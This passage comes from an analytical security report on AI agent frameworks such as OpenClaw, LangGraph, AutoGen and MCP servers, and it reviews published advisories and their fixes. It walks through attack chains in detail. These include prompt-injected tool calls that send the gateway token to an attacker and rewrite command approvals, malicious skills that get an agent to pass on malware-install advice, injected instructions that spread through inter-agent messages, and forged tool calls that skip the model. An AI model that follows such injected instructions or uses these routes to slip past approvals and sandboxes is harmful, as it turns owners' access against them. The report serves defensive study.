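How much these bypasses mattered depended on the installation. According to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026050124* (2026), a bulletin covering 31 OpenClaw flaws, one allowlist bypass worked only if the owner had added a particular utility to the permitted list. The default settings use no allowlist, so these flaws exposed only careful owners who had turned one on and were relying on it.

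### How several gateway flaws gave control of the host

The gateway case is the study's main evidence that patching one component at a time isn't enough. The attack starts with a tool call from a model the attacker has influenced and ends with the attacker running commands on the owner's machine.

Two parts of the framework let the caller choose which gateway to connect to. OpenClaw sends its access token when it connects, so a tool call that named an attacker's server would give the attacker the token. The attacker could then connect to the real gateway as an operator and rewrite the list of approved commands, using a function that passes commands to the owner's machine. The next command would run with all the owner's rights.

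Each part of this route relied on an assumption that would be reasonable if everyone were well behaved. The messaging code was written on the assumption that callers would supply a sensible address, and the tool code on the convention that addresses would be local. The gateway let anyone who could run a command change the rules about which commands could run. Reviewers had rated each flaw moderate or high, so a team that began by repairing only critical flaws would have left the whole route open.

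Suwansathit and colleagues describe three advisories but cite only two. They also call the attack unauthenticated. It does start without authentication, but the attacker needs a way to influence the model and a way to reach the gateway, which by default accepts connections only from the same machine.

The developers stopped the messaging code from accepting an address from these callers. They also made the tool code check the address against the owner's configured gateway and removed the approval functions from the set that callers can reach through the gateway. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the framework needs a single boundary where it checks who started a request, what they are requesting and whether they are allowed to have it, because no existing component had information about the whole path.

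The case supports this less well than they suggest. Once the attacker has the token, the request to change the approvals looks like the owner's, and a central checker could easily accept it. The developers added two rules, as local patches, that would have stopped the attack. One restricts where tokens may go, and the other prevents anyone from changing approvals by this route.

The one-click takeover that IBM's team used as an example is a better argument for a shared component. In that attack, the control page also sent the owner's token to an unchecked address, making it the third place with the same mistake. A single function that opened every gateway connection and refused to send a token to any address the owner hadn't approved would have prevented all three.

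### A sandbox that relied on Docker's defaults

OpenClaw's sandbox uses Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Docker isolates a container fairly well by default, but whoever starts the container can weaken that isolation by giving it access to folders on the host, connecting it to the host's network or turning off some of the operating system's protections. They can also give it access to the channel that controls Docker, which lets the software inside start new containers with any rights.

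OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them. The developers had assumed that only the owner would write those settings. But a malicious plugin, or an agent able to edit the configuration, could also write them and so choose the restrictions meant to contain it.

The repair added 691 lines and removed 6. A new 208-line module checks the settings before Docker receives them and rejects access to a list of sensitive locations on the host, as well as any directory that contains one. Suwansathit and colleagues take the line count as evidence that OpenClaw had never enforced isolation itself and had relied entirely on Docker's defaults being safe. The old code supports that conclusion regardless of the repair's length.

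Every container now goes through the new check, which makes it a shared component. However, the check only blocks places on a list, so it doesn't protect anything left off that list. A short list of permitted folders would be safer, but owners use the sandbox for many kinds of projects, and many would find their own folders missing.

### Deletions, new modules and new trust distinctions

The repairs in the study fall into three broad types. Some remove a capability, as when the developers took the approval functions out of the gateway's reach or stopped chat adapters from accepting display names as proof of identity. Deleting code takes little work and the result is hard to bypass, but deletion can break installations that used the feature. Other repairs add a module that does something no existing code did, such as the checker for Docker settings.

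The most interesting repair made OpenClaw record whether a message came from the user or from another agent. OpenClaw's agents can send messages to each other's sessions. Because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had typed them. Neither the model nor the code that builds the agent's memory could distinguish them from the user's own messages. Anyone who gained influence over one agent, perhaps through a web page it had read, could therefore give orders to every agent that agent could contact.

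OpenClaw now attaches a provenance label to such messages, identifying the source as an outside user, another session, or the system itself. The provider still receives the message as a user's turn, which preserves compatibility. But the framework adds a short note before the message to mark it as coming from another session, and the memory code skips the message so that another agent's order isn't later mistaken for something the user wanted.

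The rule about memory is the stronger of these two measures because code enforces it. The note is only advice, which a model may ignore like any other warning in its context. The framework also rejects labels with made-up values, but that check alone doesn't prove that a valid label is accurate. Under OpenClaw's current defaults, an agent outside the sandbox can still read, search and message every other agent's sessions on the same gateway.

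Suwansathit and colleagues want to extend the idea to every piece of text the model reads, including skills and tool results. The framework could then decide whether to allow a tool call based on where the instruction came from. Labeling the text is easier than working out which sentence prompted a tool call, because the call doesn't show this. A framework could treat every call as suspect once the model has read a stranger's text, but that would also block an agent from filing an invoice it had opened.

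### Skills from strangers

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills. Nothing in the model's context marks a loaded skill as a stranger's work.

One skill in the study was presented as a tool for looking up stock prices, but it did not look them up. Its text included an instruction that the owner first had to install a helper program. The agent passed this on, and an owner who followed the advice installed malware. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack as taking place entirely within the model's context, but it depended on a person running a program by hand. The command policy could not stop it because a filter on the agent's commands cannot block something the agent persuades its owner to do.

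They recommend that the registry review skills, that OpenClaw check a cryptographic signature on each one, and that third-party instructions be labeled for the model. Signatures would not have helped in this case, because a signature shows that a skill matches the registry's copy, and the attacker had published the malicious version there. A label might have helped if it had led the agent to present the advice as coming from a third party.

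There were other such cases. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the firm Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and judged 341 of them, about 12%, malicious. Koi attributed 335 of those to one campaign, so the figure mostly reflects one group's activity. VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, had examined a little over 3,000 skills and reported "hundreds" with malicious characteristics, a category that also included insecure code. OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report* gives a later figure of 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That would be a smaller share, about 8%, but the page is unsigned, so its figure is less trustworthy than Koi's.

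OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal scan every skill. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), the registry compares each skill's digital fingerprint with known ones and sends new skills for analysis. It approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily.

Scanning works best when the harmful part is in the file, and attackers soon moved it elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that contained no malware but sent people to convincing fake websites. Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported further cases in June, including two that stole data from Macs. The scanner also flags harmless skills. OpenClaw says that about 460 of the roughly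 700 moderation cases the ClawHub team closed in one spring month were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

Hardly any of this appears in the 470 advisories. Under OpenClaw's policy, installed plugins are trusted, and anyone reporting one has to show that it bypassed a boundary, not just that it behaved maliciously. The developers learned about the stock-price skill from an ordinary public bug report.

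### Bad design or heavy scrutiny

The number of advisories depends on how many flaws a program has, how much code it contains and how hard people search it. OpenClaw is extreme in both code size and scrutiny. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in mid-February that it had reached 10,000 commits (recorded code changes) from 600 contributors in under three months. Steinberger thinks researchers treat each CVE against it as a career achievement. A project with the same flaws but less scrutiny might have had far fewer advisories. Raw totals can also include duplicates, and Corgea, a company that checks software for known flaws, marks some in its OpenClaw listing.

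So the 470 reports are poor evidence that OpenClaw is badly designed. Suwansathit and colleagues studied only one framework, so their study can't show whether another would have drawn fewer reports under the same scrutiny.

The similarity between the flaws is better evidence. Popularity explains why people found so many mistakes, but not why separate chat adapters had the same one. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories in which an adapter checked its allowlist against a name that the sender could change. A researcher who finds one flaw will naturally look for others like it. That would exaggerate the pattern but couldn't create it, because the developers confirmed the flaws.

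A new adapter has repeated an old kind of mistake, which suggests that the cause was not just individual slips that could be fixed by repairing the old adapters. CraftedSignal, a feed of security notices, lists a flaw that let people outside the allowlist use command approvals through the adapter for QQ, a Chinese chat service. The affected versions begin with a test release in May, after the period of the study, and QQ was not among the fifteen platforms the study covered.

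### OpenClaw since April

The developers have done more than patch individual flaws. In April, for instance, they rebuilt the guard on sensitive settings, which had relied on a list of forbidden settings that kept falling out of date. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records that version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of settings the model may change, and the guard now refuses changes to any others. The same notice describes the model as "not a trusted principal", which is the right assumption for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

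The maintainers also moved many functions out of the core program into plugins, so an ordinary installation contains less code to attack. Vincent Koc, the project's chief architect, says in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) that they reviewed their outside libraries and reduced the number the core depends on. These changes make the core easier to defend, though installing many plugins brings back some of the risk.

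Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw later in the year. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws. None was critical, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The developers fixed them in releases 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The audit was part of a program from OpenAI, which supports the project and employs Steinberger, but Trail of Bits is an outside firm with a reputation to protect.

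The severity is encouraging, although an audit and a public record aren't directly comparable. The causes are less encouraging. Permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps. The same thing had more than one internal name, and a check on one name missed the others. The framework sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another, and a running agent could keep its access after the owner withdrew it. Suwansathit and colleagues had found much the same problems in the spring, when each layer made its own decisions about trust.

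Advisories have continued too. The security tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux, lists another flaw in command approvals, affecting releases before 2026.6.5. It arose because the gateway and the machine running the command could have different settings. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), published on September 26, describes a missing authorization check in the Slack component, which is rated high severity.

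Version 2.0, released at the end of August, focused mainly on ease of use. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it also introduced shared cloud sessions, in which several people can work with one agent. These sessions fit poorly with a trust model designed for one owner or a group of people who trust each other completely. The release also added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

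### Is patching the main task?

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that securing agent frameworks is "not primarily a matter of enumerating and patching vulnerabilities" and that developers need a coherent trust model. Their cases only partly support this. Patches closed the gateway route and were enough to fix many of the file and process flaws. Nobody has built the single policy boundary they propose for OpenClaw, so we don't know what it would take to build and run or what bugs it would have. It also would not have stopped the owner who installed malware on the agent's advice.

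Their argument is stronger for the repeated flaws, where a shared component would have saved a great deal of work. However, the advisory record can't show whether patching is enough, because the way the maintainers select reports will always make patching look more sufficient than it is. They publish reports of broken boundaries, which they can usually repair, but close reports of boundaries that never existed as expected behavior. OpenClaw's list of such closures now includes prompt injection with no further bypass, agents reading each other's sessions, and commands that run on the host without approval.

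In October, Parvez Mohammed of Techlatest tested OpenClaw version 2026.9.3 on a Mac with a small local model. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned workspace. OpenClaw's built-in audit flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem, but the file access would not lead to an advisory, because the software was working as its developers intended.

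Turning the sandbox on for everyone would probably protect more people than most of the 470 repairs, and it would need very little new code. OpenAI says it uses sandboxing, automatic review and a separate identity for the agent when it runs persistent agents of this kind. Home users are harder to convince. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained after stricter limits were placed on the agent's workspace.

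## Credentials and authentication in deployed agents

An attacker who finds a working password, or a server that doesn't require one, doesn't need the vulnerabilities listed in security advisories. On January 25, 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces that anyone on the internet could open. According to MITRE (2026), which catalogues attacks on AI systems, the researcher got credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also gained administrator rights inside the agent's container by giving the agent orders through its chat window. The open interfaces and the readable credentials would each have done less damage without the other.

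### Secrets in files, logs and the model's context

Developers usually keep a program's secrets in a text file or in an environment variable, a value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The commands an agent runs can usually read both.

Agent frameworks can also leak secrets through logs. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an OpenClaw adapter that wrote Telegram bot tokens to its debugging log. In ordinary software, this matters only if someone obtains the log. In an agent framework, secrets can also leak through script output. When a skill runs a script, the framework adds whatever the script prints to the model's context so that the model can tell whether the script worked. If the script prints a token, anyone who can question the agent, or plant text for it to read, may be able to extract it.

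In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP. They used keyword searches and code analysis to find 3,156 that might leak credentials. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it read. After reviewing the results by hand, they concluded that 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 were carelessly written.

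Debugging output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless group. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the user's access token and the longer-lasting token that renews it. The true share of skills that leak credentials is probably above 3.1%, because skills with no suspicious keywords were not run in the sandbox, and each sandbox run lasted at most two minutes.

Deleting a print statement is a simple patch, but someone has to do it in every skill. A filter in the framework that masks known secrets before text reaches the model would cover all the skills, although a script could still print a secret in an encoded form the filter doesn't recognize.

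Removing a credential from published code doesn't remove it from copies of that code, so the only way to make it useless is to revoke it at the service that issued it. Chen and colleagues found 107 skills with credentials written directly into their files. After disclosure, the developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made of the repositories. People often don't revoke exposed credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked.

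Instead of keeping secrets in plain files, a framework can use the operating system's key store, such as Keychain on a Mac or Credential Manager on Windows. The key store encrypts secrets and releases them to programs in the owner's session. This would help protect them if someone stole a backup or a web page displayed the configuration file. It helps less against a hijacked agent, because the framework must be able to fetch the secret and the agent's commands usually run as the same user. The change is worth making and affects only the component that loads secrets, but the framework would still trust the agent as much as before.

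### Servers that ask for no credential

Software for developers often has no authentication by default, on the assumption that only the developer can reach it. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, leaves authentication to whoever hosts the server, although LangChain's own cloud service checks an API key. If a team puts its own server on a public address without adding authentication, anyone can run its agents, even if LangGraph's code has no flaws.

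*InferD* (2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, describes the same habit among developers of software that runs AI models, who assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. The dashboard of Ray, a system for managing computing clusters, has no authentication by design. Ollama, which runs models on personal computers, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented setup for several users opens it to the whole network.

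In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and sent an opening message to each of the 28,715 candidates. They confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers, of which 3,233 (about 41%) let anyone use their tools without a credential.

Most of the open servers the team checked were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database that its owner had intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could have searched more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many open servers they checked, so the share that could harm someone is unknown.

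Developers can fix this weakness with a safe default. The installer generates a random token, and the server refuses every connection without it. This small patch works as long as every route into the server goes through the check. It also breaks installations that relied on open access, so developers are tempted to include a switch that turns the check off.

### Why a local connection proves little

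Every computer has a loopback address, which it uses to connect to itself. A connection from that address seems to come from someone already using the machine, so developers often accept it without a password or an approval step.

A reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to another program, shows how the assumption fails. Owners use one to give a home server a web address and encryption. Suppose an owner runs a proxy on the same machine as OpenClaw's gateway. When a stranger connects to the proxy, the proxy opens its own connection to the gateway. That connection comes from the loopback address, so it satisfies the gateway's setting to accept only local connections, and the gateway treats the stranger as the owner.

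Proxies normally add a header with the original address, but an attacker could forge one, so the gateway must accept these headers only from trusted proxies. OpenClaw now lets owners list their proxies, and it doesn't treat a connection as local if it carries forwarding headers from an unlisted proxy. This is a good patch for the gateway, though everything else on the machine still gets the privileges of being local.

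OpenClaw's chat adapters made a similar mistake. Many chat services deliver messages through webhooks, which are requests sent to a web address, and sign each request so that the receiver can check who sent it. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories about missing or faulty signature checks, and several adapters skipped the check for requests that arrived through a local proxy. In the Twilio adapter, this exception was an option that the documentation described as "less secure", and the developers deleted it.

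AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft tool for trying out teams of agents, relied on the same assumption. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack named AutoJack, in which a web page opened by an agent on a developer's machine could run programs on that machine. The page connected to the component that starts MCP servers. This component accepted connections with a local origin. The tool's general authentication check skipped it because the developers expected the component to do its own check, but nobody had written one. The component also started any program named in the request, even if the program was not an MCP server.

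The origin is the address the browser reports for the page that opened a connection. Microsoft argues that checking the origin blocks connections from a hostile site open in a person's browser but not in an agent's, because whatever a local agent loads inherits the machine's identity. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's browser would normally report the hostile site's address too. But an agent with a tool that makes connections from its own code can claim any origin, so the check gave little protection regardless.

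The maintainers routed MCP requests through the normal authentication. They also stopped the server from taking the program's details from the connection address. The server now stores those details beforehand and looks them up by a random identifier. Both patches arrived before the feature reached a packaged release, so the flaw affected only developers who had built the tool from its latest source code. Only the second patch helps users who leave authentication switched off.

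Microsoft also advises developers to run the browsing agent as a different user or in a separate container or virtual machine. This is a redesign, because the agent would no longer have the developer's access to the machine. The separation would also protect other local services, such as databases and debugging tools, that nobody has thought to secure against an agent.

### How many agents are exposed

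Several organizations have counted the OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Censys, which scans the whole internet, had found more than 21,000 by January 31, 2026, according to its *OpenClaw in the Wild*. SecurityScorecard, a security rating firm, had counted more than 135,000 by February 12, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). In late March, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live Censys query during an interview and got almost half a million, according to Claw Times. Censys's count for March 31 was 63,070, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

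The last two numbers came from the same company's data within about a week, so a change in OpenClaw's popularity can't explain the difference. The 63,070 were installations that responded to an active probe that day as OpenClaw does. Maor's query may have included old records, multiple records for one machine, or other software with a similar signature. Most of the MCP candidates that Zhou and colleagues took from search databases also didn't respond as live servers.

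The number of exposed systems also depends on whether a survey counts servers or addresses. In May, Censys found 12,520 MCP servers that required no credentials, on 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). The address count is 30% lower.

The counts also cover different periods. Penligent, a security company, notes that Bitsight's count of more than 30,000 covered January 27 to February 8, while SecurityScorecard updated its data every 15 minutes. A list that adds new installations without removing inactive ones will keep growing even as owners take their agents offline. Some of the machines may also be decoys, which only have to imitate the visible signature of a default installation, according to *InferD*.

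The figure of 63,070 is the most credible for its date. CyberDesserts presents it as a sharp fall from February's peak, but it is three times Censys's own count from the end of January. None of these totals counts only agents that a stranger could control. They also include installations that answer a probe but then require a token, which may be reasonably safe.

### Tokens sent to an address the attacker chose

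Requiring a token doesn't protect an agent if the software sends that token to an attacker, as OpenClaw's control page did in the one-click takeover CVE-2026-25253. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the attacker could then connect to the real gateway, change the sandbox and tool settings, and run commands.

The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fixed version to January 30. The fix covered the control page, but tool calls could still supply their own gateway address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) records that second flaw, which the developers fixed in version 2026.2.14, about two weeks after the first. Each patch closed the reported route. The second flaw was one of those used in the gateway attack that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed.

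The control page's new confirmation prompt also depends on the owner recognizing a wrong address. Another approach is to make a stolen credential useless. OpenClaw's gateway token was a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a hardware-bound credential, in which a private key stays inside a chip and signs each login, so the program has no reusable secret to send to the wrong address. This requires a new component at both ends of the connection.

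### Senders identified by names they can change

Chat services generally give each account a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw's adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a self-hosted chat service, accepted a match on either one when checking whether a sender was permitted. If the agent's owner had permitted "alice", any user who changed their display name to "alice" could give the agent orders.

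Telegram usernames cause the same problem more slowly, because people can give up a username and someone else can then register it. If an owner allowed a friend's username, the agent might later take orders from a stranger, even though the owner hasn't changed any settings.

The developers had tested both features, but only to confirm that matching by name worked. For Telegram, they kept one of the old tests and reversed its expected result, so it now requires the message to be blocked instead of allowed through. The 13 advisories counted by Suwansathit and colleagues also cover adapters for Discord, Google Chat, Matrix, iMessage and other services. CertiK's figure of more than 60 allowlist bypasses by mid-March is larger because it includes other causes, such as missing webhook checks.

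The patch removes the comparison by name from the Nextcloud and Telegram adapters. For Telegram, the developers also wrote a repair tool that looks up each username in an owner's settings and replaces it with the permanent number. Without this tool, the patch would have locked out people whom owners had legitimately allowed. The replacement is correct only if each username still belongs to the intended person when the tool runs.

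Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single function that every adapter would use to establish who sent a message, and they argue that it would have prevented all 13. That may be optimistic, because each adapter would still have to pass the right detail to the function. But reviewers would have one clear thing to check in every new adapter.

Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card listing its name, skills and login requirements. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, points out that nobody checks these cards, so a malicious operator can claim anything on its agent's card.

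### Keys that outlast the task

Many agents connect to outside services with a static key, a string that works until someone revokes it. The key usually works from any machine and permits everything the account can do. An agent that needs to read one emailed invoice may therefore hold a key that can also delete the mailbox and that still works months after the task is finished.

Among the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' study, 29% relied on static keys or tokens and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% used static keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. The samples differ because published source code includes many small servers that people run on their own machines, where a static key is the easiest option, while Zhou and colleagues counted only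 servers on the internet.

With OAuth, the user logs in at the service's own page and approves the program's request. The service sends a short-lived code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. The token can expire and can be limited to certain permissions, called scopes. An extra protection called PKCE makes the program prove that it started the login, so a stolen code is useless on its own.

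Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register a new program with any return address. An attacker could register one, send a victim a link to the genuine login page, and receive the authorization code once the victim approved. As with the OpenClaw control page, the software sends a credential to an address the attacker chose. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login. Another flaw, found in 81 servers, allowed logins without proper PKCE.

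The team tested only servers where programs can register themselves automatically, so a high rate of registration flaws is less surprising than it sounds. The attack also requires a victim to click and approve. OAuth security is poor in general, and an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Most of the flaws are in individual servers and can be patched there. A server can restrict return addresses, require PKCE and show users where their approval will be sent.

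Some MCP servers pass a user's token on to another service. That service then has to accept a token that wasn't issued for it, and it can't distinguish the user's calls from the server's. Other servers save one caller's authorization and reuse it for whoever calls next.

### What the MCP standard now requires

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 version added OAuth, and the June 2025 version tied tokens to particular servers. The current version came out on July 28, 2026, after Zhou and colleagues' study.

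Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's side to name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious server that keeps a token should therefore be unable to use it elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also bans servers from passing tokens on, so a server that needs another service must obtain a separate token for it. Both rules depend on the authorization server, which issues the tokens, and not every authorization server supports tying them to a destination.

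The July revision also discourages automatic registration, which the standard now keeps only for compatibility with older systems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, programs must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies it, and may not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another.

The standard still has large gaps. Authorization as a whole is optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, where the agent's commands may be able to read them. The standard recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

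The rules on scopes could also undermine narrow permissions. When a server refuses a request because the token is too limited, a program acting for a user is supposed to ask for wider permissions and keep the ones it already has, so the token's permissions can accumulate over a long session. If a hostile instruction needs a permission that the agent lacks, the agent may ask the user to approve it, and the user may well agree.

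The standard is shared, but thousands of developers have to implement it separately. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. Old servers with static keys are likely to stay in use for years.

### Keeping the secret from the agent

A more thorough fix is to stop giving the agent credentials. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. For example, to find an invoice, the agent sends the broker a request to search the mailbox. The broker checks that the task permits this, adds the access token, forwards the request to the mail service and returns only the result. The token never enters the model's context or any file the agent can open.

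The broker has to run under another account or on another machine, or a hijacked agent could read its memory or change its settings. According to *Agent Authenticator*, credential incidents often happen because safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to control. The broker must also send each credential only to the service it belongs to. If the agent could choose the destination, an attacker could collect tokens much as in the OpenClaw takeover. The broker also has to remove secrets from replies and error messages before passing them back to the agent.

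One such design came out of a US government consultation. Project Navi proposed putting a software development agent in one container, a broker in a second, and the program that carries out privileged actions in a third. The agent would receive limited permissions on a kind of lease, and a person would approve some requests. The permissions resemble the capabilities that Hardy recommended after the billing file incident. Project Navi hasn't shown how well the design works in practice.

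A broker is a redesign, because it moves the authority to use a credential out of the agent. It prevents an attacker from copying a key and using it later from elsewhere, but an attacker who controls the agent during a task can still make any request the agent is allowed to make. If the broker accepts any request to the mail service, for example, the attacker can misuse the mailbox without ever having the key.

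For that reason, a broker works best with short-lived tokens that each cover a single task. The filing task needs only read access to the mail service, so the service would reject any attempt to forward the mailbox after an injected instruction. But if the model decides what access a task needs after reading a hostile invoice, the attacker can influence that decision. The framework would have to set the permissions beforehand from the owner's request, which is difficult when the request is vague.

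### Giving the agent its own identity

Most services can't distinguish an agent from its owner because both use the same account. If the agent had a separate identity, its actions would appear under its own name in the service's records, and the owner could cut off its access without changing every password.

NIST is still working out how agent identity and authorization should work. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its open questions include what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. *Design Tenets for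 Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, followed in October.

Companies are adding their own controls without waiting for a standard. In September, Nvidia announced a platform with controls on what an agent may access and optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026).

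An identity shows which agent made a request but not whose instruction it was following. Suppose the owner asks the agent to reply to a plumber who has emailed an invoice. The agent needs permission to send mail, and it may have its own identity, a token that expires in ten minutes, and a broker that allows only a reply to the plumber's address. But the model still writes the reply, and a malicious instruction in the invoice could cause it to include private information from the mailbox.

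## Disclosures across several frameworks and the vendors' replies

Two agent frameworks from different companies can share a flaw for several reasons. They may use the same library, so that one repair to it can fix both. Their developers may have made the same common programming mistake, and then each team has to correct its own code. Or both teams may have made the same assumption about what an agent can trust, which another team starting today would probably make too. Researchers also tend to try the same idea on many products, so a long list of affected products is evidence that a flaw isn't limited to one team, but poor evidence of how common it is.

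### Old kinds of bug in six frameworks

On August 5, 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security firm Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities at Black Hat, a large security conference. According to *Black Hat 2026* (2026), they had spent a year on the work and found the flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) reports Tal's view that most of the flaws did not belong to a new class of AI vulnerability. They included mistakes programmers have been making for decades, such as allowing file paths that lead outside a permitted folder and mishandling memory.

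The LangGraph flaws are the best documented. A LangGraph component called a checkpointer saves an agent's state after each step, so that the agent can resume after an interruption or return to an earlier point. Applications can also use the checkpointer to retrieve past states that match a filter. The checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs, put part of this filter into its database query. Someone who controlled the filter could change the query to make it return a row that had never been in the database.

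The invented row was dangerous because of how LangGraph loaded saved state. Programs store objects as bytes and later rebuild them through deserialization. LangGraph's loader would run a function named in those bytes while rebuilding the object. By combining the two flaws, Check Point could run its own code on the server with a single request and reach the agent's keys, conversation history and customer data. The attack did not involve the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

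An application was exposed only if its developer ran LangGraph on their own server, stored state in SQLite or Redis (another database), and let users supply the filter. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and did not have the problem. Check Point mentions 46.5 million monthly downloads, but nobody has counted how many installations met these conditions.

LangChain fixed the query flaw in version 3.0.1 of the SQLite checkpointer, a similar flaw in version 1.0.2 of the Redis checkpointer, and the loader in LangGraph 1.0.10. Patching either the query or the loader breaks the attack chain. The loader's developers had assumed that any data loaded from the agent's database had been put there by the agent. The loader patch seems more valuable because, if loading saved state can never run code, the next flaw that lets hostile data into the database will do much less damage.

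Microsoft Agent Framework relied on the same assumption. Check Point found that one user's text could place a harmful payload in a session's saved state, and that the payload ran on the server when another user rewound the session. The two companies wrote their code separately, but both trusted saved state because their own software had saved it. This mistake is more serious in agents than in most programs because much of what agents save is text that strangers wrote.

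Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft kit for building agents, had two serious flaws. In the Python version, the code that filters search results from a document store let an attacker run programs on the host. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.39.4. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, the model could call a file-transfer function that would write to any location the model specified unless the application had added a check.

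Microsoft fixed the file function by no longer offering it to the model. As a temporary measure, it also recommended that developers restrict the function to an allowlist of paths, but this leaves the model able to write files and depends on every developer choosing the right folders. Withdrawing the function removes that ability, and application code can still call it directly. Few redesigns are this easy. This one worked because the developers had meant the function for internal use, so withdrawing it would affect hardly anyone.

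Several agent products filter commands by their text, and this approach has failed repeatedly, as it did in OpenClaw's command allowlist. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a function in Amazon's own agent kit that installed software packages and checked their names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters before building a shell command. AWS later had to fix the function again. The security firm Adversa AI found weaknesses in the text-matching command filters of 10 of 11 open-source agents.

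### Tool calls that the model never made

An agent framework is supposed to execute a tool call only when the model has just returned one. At the same conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, their name for a group of flaws in products from Amazon, Google and Vercel that allowed tool calls to run without the model having returned them. These flaws are more specific to agents, because an ordinary web application has no model whose decision it needs to confirm.

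Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a managed "harness", a ready-made loop that runs an agent on Amazon's servers. A caller sends it a list of messages, the last of which is normally written by a person. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message contained a tool call, the harness could execute it without first running the model. Only authenticated users could do this, and only with the tools configured for that harness.

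The developers had assumed that a tool call at the end of the history must have come from the model. This would be true if the harness alone could write the history. AWS now rejects any request whose final message contains a tool call supplied by the caller. It applied the fix on its own servers by July 31, so customers had nothing to install.

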